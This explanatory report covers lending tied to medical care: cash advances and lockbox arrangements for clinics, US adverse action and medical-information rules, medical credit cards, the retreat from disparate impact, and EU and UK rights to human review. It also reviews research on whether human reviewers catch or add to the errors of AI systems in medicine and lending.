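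Ryan Rosett, co-founder of the cash advance company Credibly, told Bloomberg Government that payments rise and fall with collections, so a slow month doesn't become a crisis. But a medical practice in Pennsylvania said it struggled to keep up with daily and weekly withdrawals, and a fertility clinic in Orlando said its payments had "suffocated" its operating income by about $20,000 a week. These accounts come from companies in bankruptcy or financial trouble, so they can't show how most advances turn out.

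An advance can also leave a clinic with less cash to repay its existing lender than the lender calculated. The payment forecast for the clinic's claims may still be correct, but the company that made the advance now takes part of the cash. Kara Bruce, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, told Bloomberg Government that some companies enter bankruptcy with six, seven or eight advances. The lender's credit officer should therefore check the clinic's bank statements as well as its claims, and ask about any regular withdrawals she doesn't recognize.

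### Who can collect Medicare's payments

Federal law generally requires Medicare and Medicaid to pay the provider, not its lender. Bloomberg Government explains that a lender can still hold a security interest in the claims, which gives it a right to their value if the provider doesn't repay. But the lender normally can't collect directly from Medicare or Medicaid.

Lenders usually handle this with lockbox arrangements. In a common version, Medicare pays into an account that only the clinic controls, and the clinic instructs its bank to move the money each day to an account that the lender controls. The clinic must be able to cancel that instruction. Canceling it would normally breach the loan agreement, but the clinic might spend several days' payments before the lender noticed.

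A forecast that Medicare will pay 92% of a clinic's claims doesn't show whether the money will reach the lender, so the credit officer also has to judge whether she trusts the clinic to pass it on. She might lend less against Medicare claims than against commercial ones, or check the clinic's account every day.

Funders that ignore the limits can seriously harm a provider. Prestige Healthcare Resources, a provider in Maryland, said it filed for bankruptcy after a funder claiming a right to its future income told the Medicaid office in Washington, D.C., to send Prestige's payments to the funder. Prestige said this diverted about $500,000 that it needed to operate.

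### When the clinic can ask for reasons

If a lender refuses the clinic a loan, the clinic may have a right to know why. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers business borrowers as well as consumers, and nonbank lenders as well as banks. The rules depend on the borrower's size. A business with revenue of $1 million or less in its last fiscal year gets an adverse action notice much like a consumer's, although the lender can give notice of the decision orally. The lender must either give the reasons or tell the business of its right to them.

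The lender has to tell a larger business about the decision within a reasonable time, but needs to give written reasons only if the business requests them in writing within 60 days. Most infusion clinics are probably in this group because their drugs are so expensive. At $32,000 a patient, the lowest yearly figure from the National Infusion Center Association, 32 patients would take a clinic past $1 million.

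The reasons should be specific enough for the clinic to use, such as "Your largest insurer has denied 30% of claims for one drug since June." The clinic could then check the figure and fix the problem, or show that the insurer has since reversed those denials. It would learn almost nothing from "The model's forecast was too low." The officer can give specific reasons only if the vendor's software shows her what lowered the forecast.

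The lender doesn't have to give the clinic reasons for every unfavorable decision. If the officer offers a smaller loan and the clinic accepts it, the lender doesn't owe a notice. A cut to an existing loan can count as adverse action, but generally not if the clinic agreed to the change in advance. So if a lower forecast reduces the borrowing base under a formula in the loan agreement, the lender can argue that it owes no notice. It is less clear that the clinic agreed in advance to a reserve the officer adds at her own discretion.

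A factoring company that buys the clinic's claims outright may not have to give reasons for its decisions, because the official commentary on Regulation B says that factoring is not credit. Merchant cash advance companies can try to make the same argument, but courts sometimes decide that their advances are loans. The clinic would be safer if, before signing, it negotiated the right to see the forecast behind any cut in funding, to get the officer's reasons for departing from that forecast, and to have a few days to correct mistakes before it must repay.

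## What does a lender owe a patient who borrows to pay for care?

A patient who can't pay her share of an infusion bill may borrow from a finance company, often by applying at the clinic's front desk. If an American lender refuses her, it must give her specific reasons. It may not count her illness against her or intentionally discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age. But no general American rule requires a person to make the decision. In Europe, she can usually ask for a person to review the decision.

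### Credit at the front desk

Finance companies once offered medical credit cards mainly for elective treatment, but patients now use them for basic and emergency care too, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's report *Medical Credit Cards and Financing Plans* (2023). A patient can use a card repeatedly up to its limit, while a medical instalment loan usually covers one treatment. CareCredit, one of the main card brands, grew from 4.4 million cardholders in 2013 to 11.7 million in 2023.

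Many of these cards charge deferred interest. The patient pays no interest if she pays off the whole balance within a promotional period, usually 6 to 18 months. Otherwise, the lender charges interest on the full purchase price from the day of purchase. Missing a payment can also trigger the charge, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Californians About Hidden Risks* (2026).

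The CFPB's example is a root canal and crown that cost $2,400, with six months to pay. If the patient still owes $100 at the end, the lender charges her about $324 in interest at the typical rate of 26.99%. On an ordinary credit card at 16%, the same payments would have cost her less than $120 in interest.

Most patients avoid paying deferred interest. From 2015 to 2020, lenders charged interest on 20% of health care purchases made with deferred-interest credit, and on about 34% of those made by borrowers with credit scores below 619. Borrowers with low scores also tended to get shorter promotional periods. A low score can therefore make credit more expensive for a patient even when the lender approves her and charges everyone the same rate.

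A patient's score can also affect when the clinic gets paid. PrimaHealth Credit, a lender that advertises machine-learning software for matching patients with payments they can afford, pays the provider upfront for patients with higher scores. For patients with lower scores, it pays the provider only as it collects from the patient, so the provider bears the risk of nonpayment. The CFPB warns that this could lead providers to avoid treating people who look like poor credit risks.

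### What the receptionist may do

The receptionist who presents the card works for the clinic, has no say in whether the lender approves the patient, and may not understand the terms. One patient complained to the CFPB that medical office employees "are selling a product they know little about." Another said he was billed $14,000 for services his wife never received, and that the dental office had opened a card in his name, without his consent, to pay for them. These are individual complaints, but the California Assembly Committee on Banking and Finance also describes receptionists running credit applications without patients' knowledge so they can tell the patients they have been approved.

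Clinics have a reason to promote medical credit cards, because the finance company pays them within days and takes over collection. Some states therefore limit what clinic staff may do. In New York, hospitals, other providers and their employees may not complete "any portion" of a patient's application for a medical credit card or an outside medical loan, according to the New York State Senate's *Restrictions on applications for and use of credit cards* (2024). Barclay Damon explains that the state health department lets staff answer questions and help on request, as long as patients fill out the whole form themselves. Providers must also warn patients that paying by credit card gives up legal protections for medical debt, according to a section reprinted in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Business Law*.

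California's SB 639, which took effect in July 2020, covers deferred-interest cards. Providers can still advertise these cards, but they can't sign patients up in the office or fill in the application beforehand, according to Sleep Review. They must also give the patient a written treatment plan before arranging credit, according to VIN News Service. A bill that the state Assembly's banking committee considered in April would also require providers to disclose that the product is a credit card, not a payment plan (California Assembly Committee on Banking and Finance, *AB 2746*, 2026).

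In *Medical Credit Cards and Other Medical Lending Products* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, says states should require providers' staff to refer all questions to the lender. The lender's employees should know the terms better, but they also have an interest in making the loan. They are unlikely to tell a hospital patient that she might qualify for free care, so the hospital should check whether she does before anyone mentions credit.

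### Reasons for a refusal

Once the patient's application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell her its decision. If it refuses, it must send her an adverse action notice in which it either gives the main reasons or tells her she can ask for them, as it must when it refuses a small business.

The reasons a lender gives a patient for denying credit must be the factors it actually scored or reviewed, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B. The lender needn't explain how a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. But it must disclose the factor even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If a credit report contributed to the decision, a separate law may require the lender to disclose her credit score and the factors that lowered it, but the lender must still give the specific reasons for the denial.

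When both software and a credit officer are involved, the source of the reasons depends on which of them turned the patient down.

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score was too low | The factors in the score |
| The score was high enough, but the officer refused | The factors the officer reviewed, even if the score also used them |
| The score was borderline, and the officer then refused | Both |

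A loan officer who refuses a patient with a passing score must give a reason based on something she reviewed in the patient's record. If she relied only on a gut feeling, she has no reason she can lawfully state in the refusal notice.

However, the lender doesn't need an officer. The commentary allows systems that automatically refuse anyone with, for example, a past bankruptcy, as long as the lender discloses that factor in the notice.

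Lenders can also choose the main reasons in more than one way. They may compare the patient's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Factor | Patient's points | Average, applicants who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 45 | 50 |
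| Steadiness of income | 20 | 28 | 35 |

Her biggest shortfall is in existing debts (15 points) under the first method and in past payments (25 points) under the second. Both answers are lawful, but the first is probably more useful if she wants to reapply, because it compares her with people who were only just approved. The choice of method matters more in a model with dozens of factors because, according to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

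If the clinic delivers the notice, the lender isn't liable for the clinic's mistake as long as the lender gave it accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent errors.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex algorithms. In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that a lender can't satisfy Regulation B by telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under *Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender could use the checklist of reasons in the government's sample forms only if the reasons it ticked were specific and were the main reasons for its decision.

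CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. In a Federal Register notice (2025), the agency explained that it wanted to reduce the compliance burden and was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require. It said much of its past guidance was inconsistent with the law, but it didn't single out either circular. It also described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final."

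Despite the withdrawal, Regulation B itself still bars a lender from citing only a low score, and the official commentary still requires the lender to disclose the factors it actually used. The CFPB did not change the provisions on adverse action notices when it amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026. Patients can also sue the lender themselves. But with less federal enforcement, compliance depends more on patients, who can rarely tell whether the reason in the letter is the real one.

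### Can a language model explain a credit score?

A lender might want a language model to write the reasons for a credit decision. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can identify the factors behind a score. They used 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub, made between 2007 and 2011, with 24 facts about each. They trained two models to predict default, one that adds up weighted factors and one that combines many decision trees. They then used standard mathematical methods to rank the factors behind each prediction.

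In the first of two tasks, the researchers gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the ranking and asked them to reproduce it. The models made one error in 3,000 attempts, when Claude changed a count of late payments over two years to a count over two months.

In the second task, the language model was given the borrower's data and the predicted chance of default, but not the ranking, and was asked to name the four most important factors. On average it got 6% to 23% of them right, depending on the language model and the default model. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would get about 17% right, so three of the six combinations did worse than guessing. With two worked examples, the averages rose to between 18% and 52%, so even the best combination got only about two of the four factors right.

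Geng and colleagues suggest that without the ranking, the language models probably fall back on general ideas about credit risk. That would make their mistakes hard to notice, because "too much existing debt" sounds like a sensible reason to refuse a loan even if the score depended mostly on something else. A patient told this could spend a year paying off debt and then be refused again for the same undisclosed reason.

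Newer language models may be better at guessing the reasons for a credit decision, but Regulation B requires the actual reasons, so the lender should take them from the scoring software. The first task supports using a language model only to pass those reasons on. The test was limited because the models listed factors without explaining whether each one helped or hurt the borrower, and they wrote no letters to applicants.

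### What the lender may do with medical information

A lender that finances medical care often learns what the care is. A federal regulation, 12 CFR 1022.30, generally bars the lender from obtaining or using medical information to decide whether someone qualifies for credit. Two exceptions matter most for medical loans.

The first covers medical facts that are also financial, such as the size of a hospital debt. The lender may use them if it treats them no worse than similar nonmedical facts and ignores the patient's condition, treatment and prognosis. In the regulation's example, an applicant owes $20,000 to a hospital and $20,000 to a retailer, and both debts are more than 90 days late. A lender that would refuse anyone with two such debts may refuse her. The CFPB tried to restrict the use of medical debt further, but a court vacated its rule in 2025, according to CarePayment, a patient-financing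 company.

The second exception lets a medical lender check what the loan is for. If a patient asks for $10,000 for cosmetic surgery and the surgeon confirms that it costs $5,000, the lender may offer only $5,000. It may also refuse the loan if the surgeon reports that no operation is planned.

Suppose a patient at the infusion clinic asks to borrow $6,000 for a year of treatment. The lender may call the clinic to confirm that she is due to have the infusions and that her share of the cost is $6,000, but in deciding whether to lend, it must not consider that people with her disease often have to stop working.

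A credit model could make that inference without anyone intending it to. If its training data included the drug or the clinic's specialty, it might associate cancer treatment with default and give cancer patients lower scores. The lender would then be using a patient's type of treatment against her. The same problem would arise if the lender bought the clinic vendor's denial forecast to estimate how much of the bill she would owe, because that forecast depends partly on her diagnosis. The lender's safest course is to keep such data out of the credit model and use it only to verify the purpose and the price.

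### Discrimination without intent

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognized an "effects test", also called disparate impact. Under this test, a lender could break the law without intending harm if it used a neutral rule that excluded members of a protected group far more often than other people. The lender could defend the rule by showing that it served a legitimate business need that a less harmful alternative couldn't meet as well.

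For example, a model that predicts default might give lower scores to patients whose income arrives in a single monthly deposit. Many retired people are paid that way, so the lender would refuse more older patients. If total monthly income predicted default just as well and excluded fewer older patients, the lender would have had trouble defending its use of deposit frequency.

The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. A neutral factor now violates the federal regulation only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or hurt a protected group. This standard works poorly for software because a model can learn the monthly-deposit pattern from old loans without anyone at the lender knowing. An older patient would have to show that someone intended the result, when possibly no one did.

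The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a trait and contains no language about effects (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The agency is also concerned that the old disparate impact test could push lenders to balance their decisions by race, which might be unconstitutional. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog for the lending industry, welcomes the change partly because it lets lenders use advanced models with more confidence.

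NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) objects that the CFPB has abandoned a reading of the Act that regulators and courts had shared for 50 years. The Supreme Court found an effects test in employment law in 1971, and congressional reports show that lawmakers wanted the same approach for credit. The Court also found one in housing law in 2015, but it relied on a phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which the credit statute lacks. That difference in wording gives the CFPB some support, although the history favors its critics.

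Twenty-one state attorneys general opposed the change, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. Courts don't have to accept the CFPB's interpretation, so patients can still argue that the statute itself includes an effects test.

Disparate impact claims can also still be brought under the Fair Housing Act, but only for home loans and other credit tied to housing. Medical cards and most medical loans are unsecured, so the federal change affects them fully. A patient's protection now depends more on where she lives. New Jersey has adopted regulations that expressly apply disparate impact to lending, and Consumer Finance Monitor also lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York as states whose officials may pursue such cases. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of the state's own law on the day the CFPB published its rule.

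Regulation B's bans on discrimination and on discouraging applicants also apply to clinics that regularly refer patients to lenders, but the ban on discouragement now covers only words and images, not practices. A clinic could still be liable if its receptionist tells an older patient that the lender won't approve someone her age. But if the receptionist just never mentions the card to older patients, they would find it harder to bring a claim.

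### Europe's right to a human decision

Unlike American law, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, by default, not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it affects them significantly, as a refusal of credit does. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the lender must let the patient obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

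A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The EU's highest court addressed a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the figure and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have no remedy against the agency that knew how the score worked, and the lender would have little to tell her.

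The court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on an outside agency's score for Article 22 to apply to the agency. If a medical lender refused 99 of every 100 patients who scored below a cutoff, Article 22 would almost certainly apply. If the lender's officers read those patients' files and approved 30 of every 100, the agency would have a better argument that people were making the decisions.

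Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member countries were to apply through national laws from November 20, 2026, an applicant can ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a credit officer made the final decision. She can get a clear explanation of the assessment, express her view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive doesn't require the reviewer to change the result. The directive also bars lenders from using health data in the assessment, a simpler rule than the American one, which has exceptions.

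The EU's AI Act classes software that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. Because this rule is about individuals, it wouldn't normally cover a model that scores an incorporated infusion clinic. The developer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The lender must assign that oversight to qualified staff, as must a hospital that uses high-risk AI. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027.

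Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Lenders can now let software decide alone without meeting one of the old narrow exceptions, unless the decision uses health data or other especially sensitive information. They must still tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old exception for contracts already allowed many automated loan decisions with similar safeguards, so the change affects lenders more than the patients they refuse.

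The British act treats a decision as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". An officer who clicks through 300 refusals an hour probably isn't meaningfully involved, so the patients she refused would keep their right to have a person review the decision.

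## Does human review catch the model's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of a model's mistakes, but they also reverse some of its correct decisions. In experiments with clinicians and lenders, human judgment has sometimes reduced errors and sometimes added to them. Many of these experiments compare people with software to people without it, so they can't show whether the software would have done better alone.

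### When review reduces errors

Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share d of its errors and spoils a share f of its right answers. After her review, the share of wrong answers is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part counts the errors she misses, and the second counts the errors she adds.

If the infusion clinic's software gets 10% of claims wrong, a batch of 1,000 contains 100 errors. A biller who corrects 30% of the errors but wrongly changes 5% of the 900 correct claims fixes 30 claims and introduces 45 new errors, so the error rate rises to 11.5%. A biller who corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct claims fixes 60 and introduces 18 new errors, so the rate falls to 5.8%.

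The reviewer breaks even when she fixes exactly as many answers as she spoils, which means that ed equals (1 − e)f. Dividing both sides by ef gives:

d/f = (1 − e)/e

A reviewer corrects some share of the model's errors (d) but also wrongly changes some share of its correct outputs (f). Review reduces total errors only if d/f is higher than the ratio of correct outputs to errors, which is 9 when the model's error rate is 10%. At that error rate, review by the first biller, whose d/f is 6, adds errors, while review by the second, whose d/f is 30, reduces them.

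| Model's error rate | Break-even d/f | Most right answers that a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 25.7% |

More accurate software is harder for a human reviewer to improve on. If the software has become more accurate since last year, a biller whose corrections improved last year's results could be making this year's worse, even though she works the same way.

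For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. But the clinic can't always tell which overrides were right. If the biller adds a missing date and the insurer pays, nobody knows whether the insurer would have paid without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the same problem in a Wisconsin court. When a judge requires cash bail, researchers can't observe what the defendant would have done if released without it.

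The formula also counts every error equally. Suppose each error the first biller fixes saves the clinic $1,000, and each error she introduces costs it $100 in delay. Her review is then worth $25,500 per 1,000 claims, even though it increases the number of errors.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the software didn't prompt her. A biller who submits a faulty claim because the software didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

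In one of the clearest experiments, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each rate 50 mammograms. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Overall errors if 30% of suggestions are wrong |
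|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the formula to the experiment's results. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong 30% of the time. Only the most experienced radiologists did better, and only barely. If that group behaved the same way with software that was wrong 10% of the time, they would err in about 21% of cases, about twice the software's rate. Real products may err less often, or in ways that are easier to notice.

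In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Some of the AI predictions were deliberately biased, for example by treating old age as a sign of pneumonia, and these lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians could see which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction, which should have exposed the bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

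People also defer more when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A biller can confirm a missing date in seconds, but to check a diagnosis she has to read the note and perhaps ask the physician. She may therefore be most likely to accept the software's suggestion when an error would matter most.

Two recent studies of pathologists report much lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. In another 29, the advice led them to correct a mistake. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of lung diagnosis in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6%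 of observations. By a strict definition, pathologists adopted the AI's error in 0.2% of observations.

These percentages are shares of all cases, not just those where the AI was wrong, so they aren't comparable with the mammogram results. If a model errs in 1% of cases and misleads people in 0.2% of cases, one in five of its errors misleads them. But the lung trial found that AI assistance improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

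### Trials with language models

In an influential 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, a now-old language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. The physicians with GPT-4 may have rejected good answers or not asked it the right questions.

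Physicians gained more when they received the model's answers directly. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions, and then revised their answers with help from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those whose patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% among those whose patient was a Black woman.

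In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), accuracy across 736 answers by 46 physicians rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted the right answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 35.4% of the time.

Citations made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct.

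| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

On these figures, citations increase the total number of correct answers only if the model is right in at least 57% of the disagreements in which one side is right. The comparison is rough, because advice with a citation may have differed from other advice in other ways. Still, when billing software quotes a coverage rule next to each suggestion, the biller may take the quotation as proof without checking whether the rule applies.

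Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers couldn't reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment. The doctors were therefore probably not copying the assessment, but the test doesn't show whether they caught its mistakes.

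### When loan officers' judgment helps

A large American car lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either human underwriters or software, and made about 140,000 loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports that the software's loans were 10.2% more profitable and defaulted 1.6 percentage points less often. Part of the extra profit came from borrowers, who paid interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher.

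The published version of *Rise of the Machines* found that human underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on complicated loans and on loans just below an internal limit. Loans above 125% of the car's value needed special approval and a higher interest rate, so underwriters who wanted to win business had a reason to favor risky borrowers slightly under that limit. After three years, the software's loans in this range had defaulted 8 percentage points less often than the underwriters' loans.

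These underwriters worked without seeing the automated system's decisions, so the study doesn't measure how well people review a model. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) comes closer to doing so, with a field experiment on 428 companies that let business customers pay later, as the infusion clinic's drug supplier does. All the companies received credit limits recommended by a model, and a randomly chosen half also got a slider for adjusting the limits to reflect their own knowledge.

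Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among companies with the slider. The benefit came mainly from private customers that had no public financial statements or social media accounts. For private customers with social media accounts, the adjustments made no detectable difference.

Payment got worse when suppliers had the slider and were competing with other suppliers for the same customers. The same suppliers' total orders grew, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the model in other ways, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the model.

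The two studies' results on difficult cases seem to conflict, since people did worst on complicated car loans but best with customers the model had little data on. This is probably because a supplier deals with its customers and learns things that aren't in the model's data. A car loan underwriter mostly works from the same application as the software, and so usually has no extra facts to help with a complicated loan.

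In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern at a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used soft information, such as an impression from a conversation, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

Human review can catch a model's mistakes only if reviewers can tell when the model is wrong. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked 732 online workers to estimate the chance that each of 40 LendingClub borrowers would default. Most ways of showing them a model's estimate made their predictions more accurate. But they couldn't judge how accurate the model or their own predictions were, and they didn't rely on the model more when it performed better. The participants were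 not loan officers, who might do better.

### A test for replacing individual doctors

Comparing software with the average doctor can be misleading. Suppose a cautious doctor flags 80% of risky pregnancies and 50% of normal ones, while a less cautious doctor flags 40% and 10%. Their averages are 60% and 30%. Software that also flags 30% of normal pregnancies might catch 68% of risky ones and so look better than the doctors, even if it would catch no more than either doctor when set to her false-alarm rate.

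Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, therefore compare software with each doctor separately. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate the doctor's true positive rate, which is the share of abnormal outcomes she predicted, and her false positive rate, which is the share of normal outcomes she wrongly flagged.
2. Calculate the same two rates for the software at every possible cutoff for calling a case risky. Plotted together, these pairs form a curve.
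3. Use the number of cases the doctor has handled to estimate how far her true rates might be from her measured ones.
4. Replace her only if there is at least a 95% probability that one cutoff on the curve beats her, with no more false alarms and at least as many correct predictions.

The researchers applied this to free checkups for Chinese couples planning a pregnancy. They had the results of 584 doctors with more than 300 cases each, and a model that predicted abnormal births from 168 facts about each couple. The test replaced 269 of the doctors (46.1%) with the model. On cases set aside for testing, the model and the remaining doctors together had a true positive rate of 33.2%, compared with 22.6% for all the doctors, a relative increase of 46.6%. The false positive rate fell from 20.7% to 18.6%.

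At the dataset's overall rate, about 54 of every 1,000 pregnancies would have an abnormal outcome. The doctors would catch about 12 of them, and the combination about 18. The combination would also raise about 20 fewer false alarms, but would still miss two-thirds of the abnormal outcomes.

The number of doctors replaced depends heavily on whether the burden of proof falls on the doctor or the software. When the researchers instead replaced every doctor who hadn't clearly beaten the software, they kept only six or seven. For about 300 of the 584, therefore, the data couldn't show which was better. Doctors with more cases were also more likely to be replaced, because their rates were easier to measure, so a poor doctor with few cases would be kept for lack of evidence.

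The test assumes that each doctor weighs missed risks against false alarms the same way for every patient. If a doctor flags a patient more readily because a missed problem would harm that patient more, the test may wrongly count her judgment as inaccuracy. Feng and colleagues note that lending raises a similar problem because the size of a loan affects both the chance of default and how much the lender loses.

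A clinic could adapt the method to a biller who has predicted the outcomes of several hundred claims, but it would be of little use for a credit officer with only 12 clinics. It also doesn't measure review, because it gives each doctor's cases either to her or to the software. The researchers found no combination of doctors and software that beat the software's own curve on the real data. They did find one in a simulation where many doctors made good use of facts the software lacked.

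### Green's critique of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who ran the loan experiment with Chen, surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect, such as recognizing and overriding a wrong recommendation. Second, requiring human oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable, and it lets agencies and vendors shift blame to the person who is supposed to catch the faults.

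Green would require agencies to explain, before using an algorithm, why it suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. For Medicare's WISeR trial, this would have meant testing beforehand whether the reviewing clinicians could spot wrong recommendations.

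An earlier study was more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had information from the calls and could consult other records, while Green and Chen's participants saw only the facts the model had used.

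The Wisconsin court experiment partly supports each side. As Green would expect, giving judges the software's recommendation didn't make their bail decisions more accurate. But the researchers estimated that replacing the judges with software would have made the decisions worse.

Green asks for evidence that oversight works, and the hotline study is the kind he wants. He doesn't claim that oversight can never work, so neither study refutes him. His argument also does little to weaken the moral reasons for having humans decide, since a patient may need someone with the power to reconsider her case even if that person rarely finds an error.

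### What makes review better

More time may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice misled the pathologists, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The researchers had too few cases for a firm conclusion. In another GPT-4 trial, which *AI Consilium* summarizes, physicians with the model made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. A clinic that cuts the time for each case when it introduces software may lose some of the benefit.

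The evidence is better for having people judge a case before they see the software's answer. Green and Chen compared this with four other ways of presenting the estimate, including explaining it and filling it in as the default answer. Participants who made their own prediction first and then revised it did best, both on loans and on a similar task about criminal defendants. But in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarized in *AI Consilium*, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. People can also still abandon their own first answer, as the pathologists did 38 times.

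Managers can also encourage disagreement with the model. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by information systems professor Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. The break-even ratio still applies, so managers should count wrong overrides as well as right ones.

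Feedback seems to help when there is a pattern to learn. In an experiment by Luong (2021), people evaluated loan applications over ten rounds with an AI that favored one group, and they gradually learned to correct for its bias. In Green and Chen's experiment, every group with software reliably did better than people without it, except the group that learned the result of each case right away. A single default is weak evidence of whether the prediction was reasonable, since a borrower with a 10% risk will sometimes default. The infusion clinic's biller would probably learn more from a monthly table of forecasts and payments for each drug than from single claims.

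Accurate estimates of a model's uncertainty can help direct reviewers to the cases where they are most useful. Suppose the clinic's software rates 800 of 1,000 claims as high confidence and gets 20 of them wrong. It rates the other 200 as low confidence and gets 80 wrong. If the first biller from the formula reviews every claim, errors rise from 100 to 115. If she reviews only the 200 low-confidence claims with the same accuracy, she corrects 24 errors and introduces six, so the total falls to 82. She also has five times as long for each claim.

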